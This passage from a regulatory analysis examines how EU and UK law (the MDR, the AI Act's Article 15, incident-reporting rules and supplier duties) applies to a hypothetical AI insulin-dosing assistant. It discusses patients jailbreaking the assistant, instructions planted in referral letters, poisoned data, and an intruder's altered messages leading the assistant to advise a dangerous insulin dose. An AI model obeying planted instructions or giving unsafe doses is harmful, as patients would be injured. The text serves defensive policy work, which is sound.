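The cheapest controls are among the most useful. An administrator may need only a few minutes to remove the assistant's permission to write to the chart, and setting up a display of the allergy list may take a day or two. A small hospital should pay for these, a tested off switch and a good contract before it pays for its own attack testers. It should also avoid running its own model, because even if the licence is free, the hospital would have to pay people to maintain the model.

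## European and British rules

A manufacturer that sells the dosing device in the European Union must follow two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, covers the whole product. The AI Act covers AI in every industry and has extra duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI that needs outside approval before sale. The AI Act calls the manufacturer a "provider" and the hospital a "deployer". Britain regulates AI devices through device law alone.

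### Security in the device rules

Annex I of the MDR, which applies to every device, requires manufacturers to develop software in line with the state of the art, including in information security. They must specify the IT security measures the software needs, and protect the device as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop it working as intended. They must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

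The requirement that software perform repeatably and reliably is hard for foundation models to meet, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The dosing device's calculator meets it easily, but the manufacturer would have to show that the device's conversational answers vary only in ways that do not affect safety.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, explains the security requirements in its guidance MDCG 2019-16. The guidance is not binding, and the committee last revised it in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT launched. It describes much the same routine as the FDA's advice. But Annex I itself does not mention a software bill of materials or a disclosure plan, both of which section 524B requires.

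European law requires outside review for more software than American law does. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a medium-risk device, and belongs in a higher class if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone. A notified body (an independent organisation approved by a government to assess products) must examine devices in these classes before they are sold. The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support, so some tools that the FDA does not regulate need a certificate in Europe.

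### Whether Article 15 covers jailbreaks

Article 15 of the AI Act is the closest European law comes to a rule about breakable safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, manufacturers need measures against poisoned training data, manipulated pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err (termed "adversarial examples" or "model evasion" in the Act).

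This wording covers hidden instructions, because someone who plants one in a referral letter is an unauthorised third party trying to alter the output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) applies the same paragraph to hiring software, and its checklist for developers includes protection against text hidden in the documents a model reads.

A patient who jailbreaks her own insulin assistant is a harder case, because she is an authorised user and hardly a third party. The list of measures includes inputs designed to cause a mistake, without specifying who writes them, but a manufacturer could argue that the list only spells out the duty concerning third parties. Another paragraph of Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with people, which fits a confused patient better than one who deliberately bypasses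 the safeguards. Article 9 separately requires manufacturers to manage the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, interprets robustness under Article 15 as covering deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards, whether by users or third parties. This is probably right, at least when the jailbreak raises the dose above the clinician's maximum. If the dose stays the same, Article 9 fits better.

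European legislators wrote a clearer rule for a different harm in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December, can apply even to a system built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The explanatory text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and filters among the possible safeguards. According to this text, providers should account for foreseeable ways around the safeguards and take corrective measures when someone reports one.

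Article 15 has no such language, so a manufacturer's lawyer could argue that it must be read more narrowly. Regulators could instead borrow the test, which would work as well for insulin doses as for images.

A standard may settle the question before a court does. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, held a public enquiry on the draft European standard prEN 18282 until 15 July. The summary of the draft in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* closely follows the list of attacks in Article 15. If the final standard includes tests in which the patient is the attacker, manufacturers will know what to do.

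### Medical devices have until August 2028

Article 15 does not yet bind device manufacturers. The high-risk rules for AI in medical devices were due to apply on 2 August 2027, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 August 2028 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the change, with 174 abstentions.

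Even then, many devices will be exempt. If a manufacturer lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A dosing device launched in July 2028 could stay outside Article 15 for years. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include devices for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

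This exemption could discourage manufacturers from repairing weak safeguards. For example, replacing a model that patients can easily jailbreak may be a significant design change, which would end the exemption and bring the whole device under the AI Act. The Commission should state in its guidance that a change made only to strengthen a safeguard does not end the exemption.

The July regulation also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which is one of the ways AI can be classed as high-risk. AI that only assists users or makes a product more convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. The maker of the dosing device might argue that its chatbot is only a convenient way to reach the calculator, but a chatbot that overlooks the symptoms of low blood sugar could endanger health.

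### The unfinished reform of the device rules

Device manufacturers had hoped to avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties altogether. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament argued for lighter AI Act duties on products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final deal in May exempted machinery from most of the Act but left medical devices in. The industry association MedTech Europe, which had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, expressed disappointment in *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

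The July regulation makes a smaller concession. It requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where AI Act duties can be limited because a product's own law gives equal or better protection. (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the date as 2028, but the regulation gives 2027.) The case for limiting duties on safeguards is weak because the MDR covers unauthorised access but does not mention poisoned data or inputs designed to mislead a model.

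A separate reform could go much further. *Medical devices*, written by Amand-Eeckhout (2026) for the Parliament's research service, explains that on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the device regulations after an evaluation found that they caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI by moving devices to the part of the AI Act's annex that now covers machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 15, apply directly to products in that part.

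The Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The reform is not yet law because the full Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a text.

*EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, presents the change as a way to make the rules more predictable and remove overlapping duties. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned on the day of the vote that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning about the AI Act is reasonable. If devices leave the Act before the device rules include Article 15's list of attacks, European law will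 have no explicit requirement that a medical chatbot resist planted instructions.

To avoid this gap, the device reform should include the same order that legislators gave the Commission for machinery. When they moved machinery out, they required the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Commission's proposal would also improve security by requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, even if no patient has been seriously hurt. This requirement would suit a jailbreak that is spreading online.

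### One injury under three reporting systems

Three sets of European incident rules could apply to the dosing device. The MDR's vigilance rules require manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national device regulator. Article 73 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important services, covers hospitals above a certain size and most larger device manufacturers.

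Suppose the current rules still apply in March 2029 and the dosing device went on sale that January. Patients at a hospital's diabetes clinic use it through the hospital's own portal. An intruder alters one patient's messages in the portal, and the assistant tells her to inject 60 units of insulin, though the calculator shows 20. She injects 60 and needs emergency treatment. The clinic finds out at 9 a.m. on 1 March and tells the manufacturer immediately.

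| Law | Who reports | What the report covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR | Manufacturer | The injury | 11 March if the harm was unanticipated, otherwise 16 March |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Manufacturer | Only a breach of fundamental rights | No report for the injury |
| NIS2 | Hospital | The intrusion, if significant | Early warning by 9 a.m. on 2 March, fuller notice by 9 a.m. on 4 March, final report by 4 April |

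The MDR gives manufacturers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The two-day limit might apply if the same attack were reaching patients across a country. The Commission's proposed reform would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days, which is what American manufacturers usually have. That seems too long for a hosted product that can hurt many people in a week.

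The MDR also covers incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a pharmacist stops the patient from injecting 60 units, the manufacturer has to report the near miss once it learns of it. But as in the United States, the pharmacist may have no duty to tell anyone. The MDR leaves it to EU countries to encourage reports from health workers and patients, and only some countries require them.

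Article 73 of the AI Act has similar deadlines. Standard Intelligence, a compliance website, lists 2 days for widespread infringements and disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious incidents. But the Act limits the article's use for medical devices. As Taylor Wessing (2025) explained when the Commission published draft guidance on the article, manufacturers report harm to health only under device law and use the AI Act report for infringements of fundamental rights.

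Ghosh and colleagues found that models refused unsafe medical requests at different rates in different languages. If the assistant reliably kept to the dose limit in German but not in Turkish, the manufacturer might have to report possible discrimination, normally within 15 days.

Hospitals have a shorter deadline under the AI Act. They must tell the manufacturer about a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) invited comments on the draft until 7 November that year.

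NIS2 is the fastest of the three systems, but it covers compromised services and data. An incident is significant if it could severely disrupt the hospital's services or cause considerable harm to other people. Here an intruder changed data in the hospital's portal and a patient was badly hurt, so the hospital should report. National laws implementing the directive may add thresholds.

If the patient jailbroke the assistant herself, NIS2 probably does not apply, because nobody has compromised the hospital's systems. The manufacturer should still report the injury by the same deadline as before. It might call the jailbreak "abnormal use", which European guidance distinguishes from reportable user error, but that term is for deliberate acts that the manufacturer could not reasonably have guarded against. Here the manufacturer could have taken the reasonable precaution of showing only fixed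 text about doses.

### What model suppliers owe directly

The AI Act also regulates the model supplier, which American device law regulates only through the manufacturer. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act applies to anyone placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the supplier is based. The suppliers' duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

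Article 53 requires suppliers to document their models and to give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most powerful. In the United States, the FDA has only raised the idea of suppliers voluntarily giving it such information.

Article 55 adds four duties for suppliers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as presenting "systemic risk". Suppliers must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The law firm Freshfields points out that this reporting duty is separate from the one in Article 73.

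These duties will be of limited help to the maker of the dosing device. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons, so a supplier could meet Article 55 without testing how its model answers questions about insulin. *Regulating AI Agents* also explains that cybersecurity at the model level is mainly about preventing theft or copying, while resistance to manipulation is the responsibility of whoever makes the finished system. A general account of a model's limitations also will not show the manufacturer when the supplier has relaxed a filter.

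Article 25 is more useful because it will require the manufacturer of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act. The manufacturer could use this agreement to ask for notice of filter changes. Many suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is free. The July regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

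Article 25 starts to apply to medical devices in August 2028, along with the other high-risk duties. It would no longer cover these devices if the device reform moves them out of that part of the Act. Articles 53 and 55 would still apply because they regulate the model itself. The reform could therefore remove the strongest European duty on suppliers to cooperate with device manufacturers. American manufacturers already have to negotiate that cooperation themselves.

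### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

European law is clearer than American law about the hospital-run model. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make devices for its own patients without a certificate, on several conditions. The device must still meet Annex I, including its security requirements. The hospital must have a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, review experience from clinical use and correct any problems. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

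The hospital also has to justify why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs equally well. A hospital that fine-tuned an open-weight model in 2025 might have had a good case. That case weakens as companies win approval for similar products, so the hospital should review it every year.

These conditions require roughly what a careful hospital would do anyway, and they make clear who is responsible when a safeguard fails. But no notified body has to assess the model. Under the AI Act, a device is high-risk only if medical device law requires a third-party assessment. An in-house device does not need one, so the hospital-run model would probably fall outside Article 15, even though it has no manufacturer to patch it and hospital staff may have weakened its refusals by fine-tuning it.

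A hospital that adapts a finished chatbot for a high-risk medical use may become the resulting system's provider under the EU AI Act. The chatbot's original provider must then tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly stated that the chatbot is not to be turned into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably include this statement in their terms of use, so hospitals should check for it before they start.

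### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats AI with a medical purpose as a medical device under regulations from 2002, which Parliament has amended many times. Those rules put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare compliance without an outside assessment. The MHRA has long planned to move riskier software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

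The MHRA has also been testing how well the old rules suit AI. In its AI Airlock programme, launched in 2024, manufacturers work with the regulator on problems such as detecting errors in generated text and monitoring a product after sale. Unlike Utah's pilots, the Airlock mainly produces evidence about how to regulate, so it poses less risk to patients but takes longer to benefit them.

New rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting and reviewing evidence about each device in use, and the deadlines for reporting serious incidents are 2, 10 and 15 days, as in the EU. The rules apply to software but do not mention jailbreaks or model versions. The maker of the dosing device could fill that gap by including its nightly attack tests in its plan.

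Britain does more than the United States to regulate the records assistant. NHS England advised in April 2025 that tools which use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices. The health service in England also has two mandatory clinical safety standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0160 requires a hospital to assess the hazards of a new system and have a suitably trained clinician oversee that work. Obvious hazards include a summary that leaves out an allergy and the planted instruction that might cause it.

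British rules are likely to change further. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. From December 2025 to February 2026 the commission asked the public how the rules should change, how to keep patients safe as products evolve, and how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, health care organisations and clinicians. For products built on foundation models, that division also needs to include the model supplier, because British device law, like American law, places its duties on the manufacturer of the finished product.
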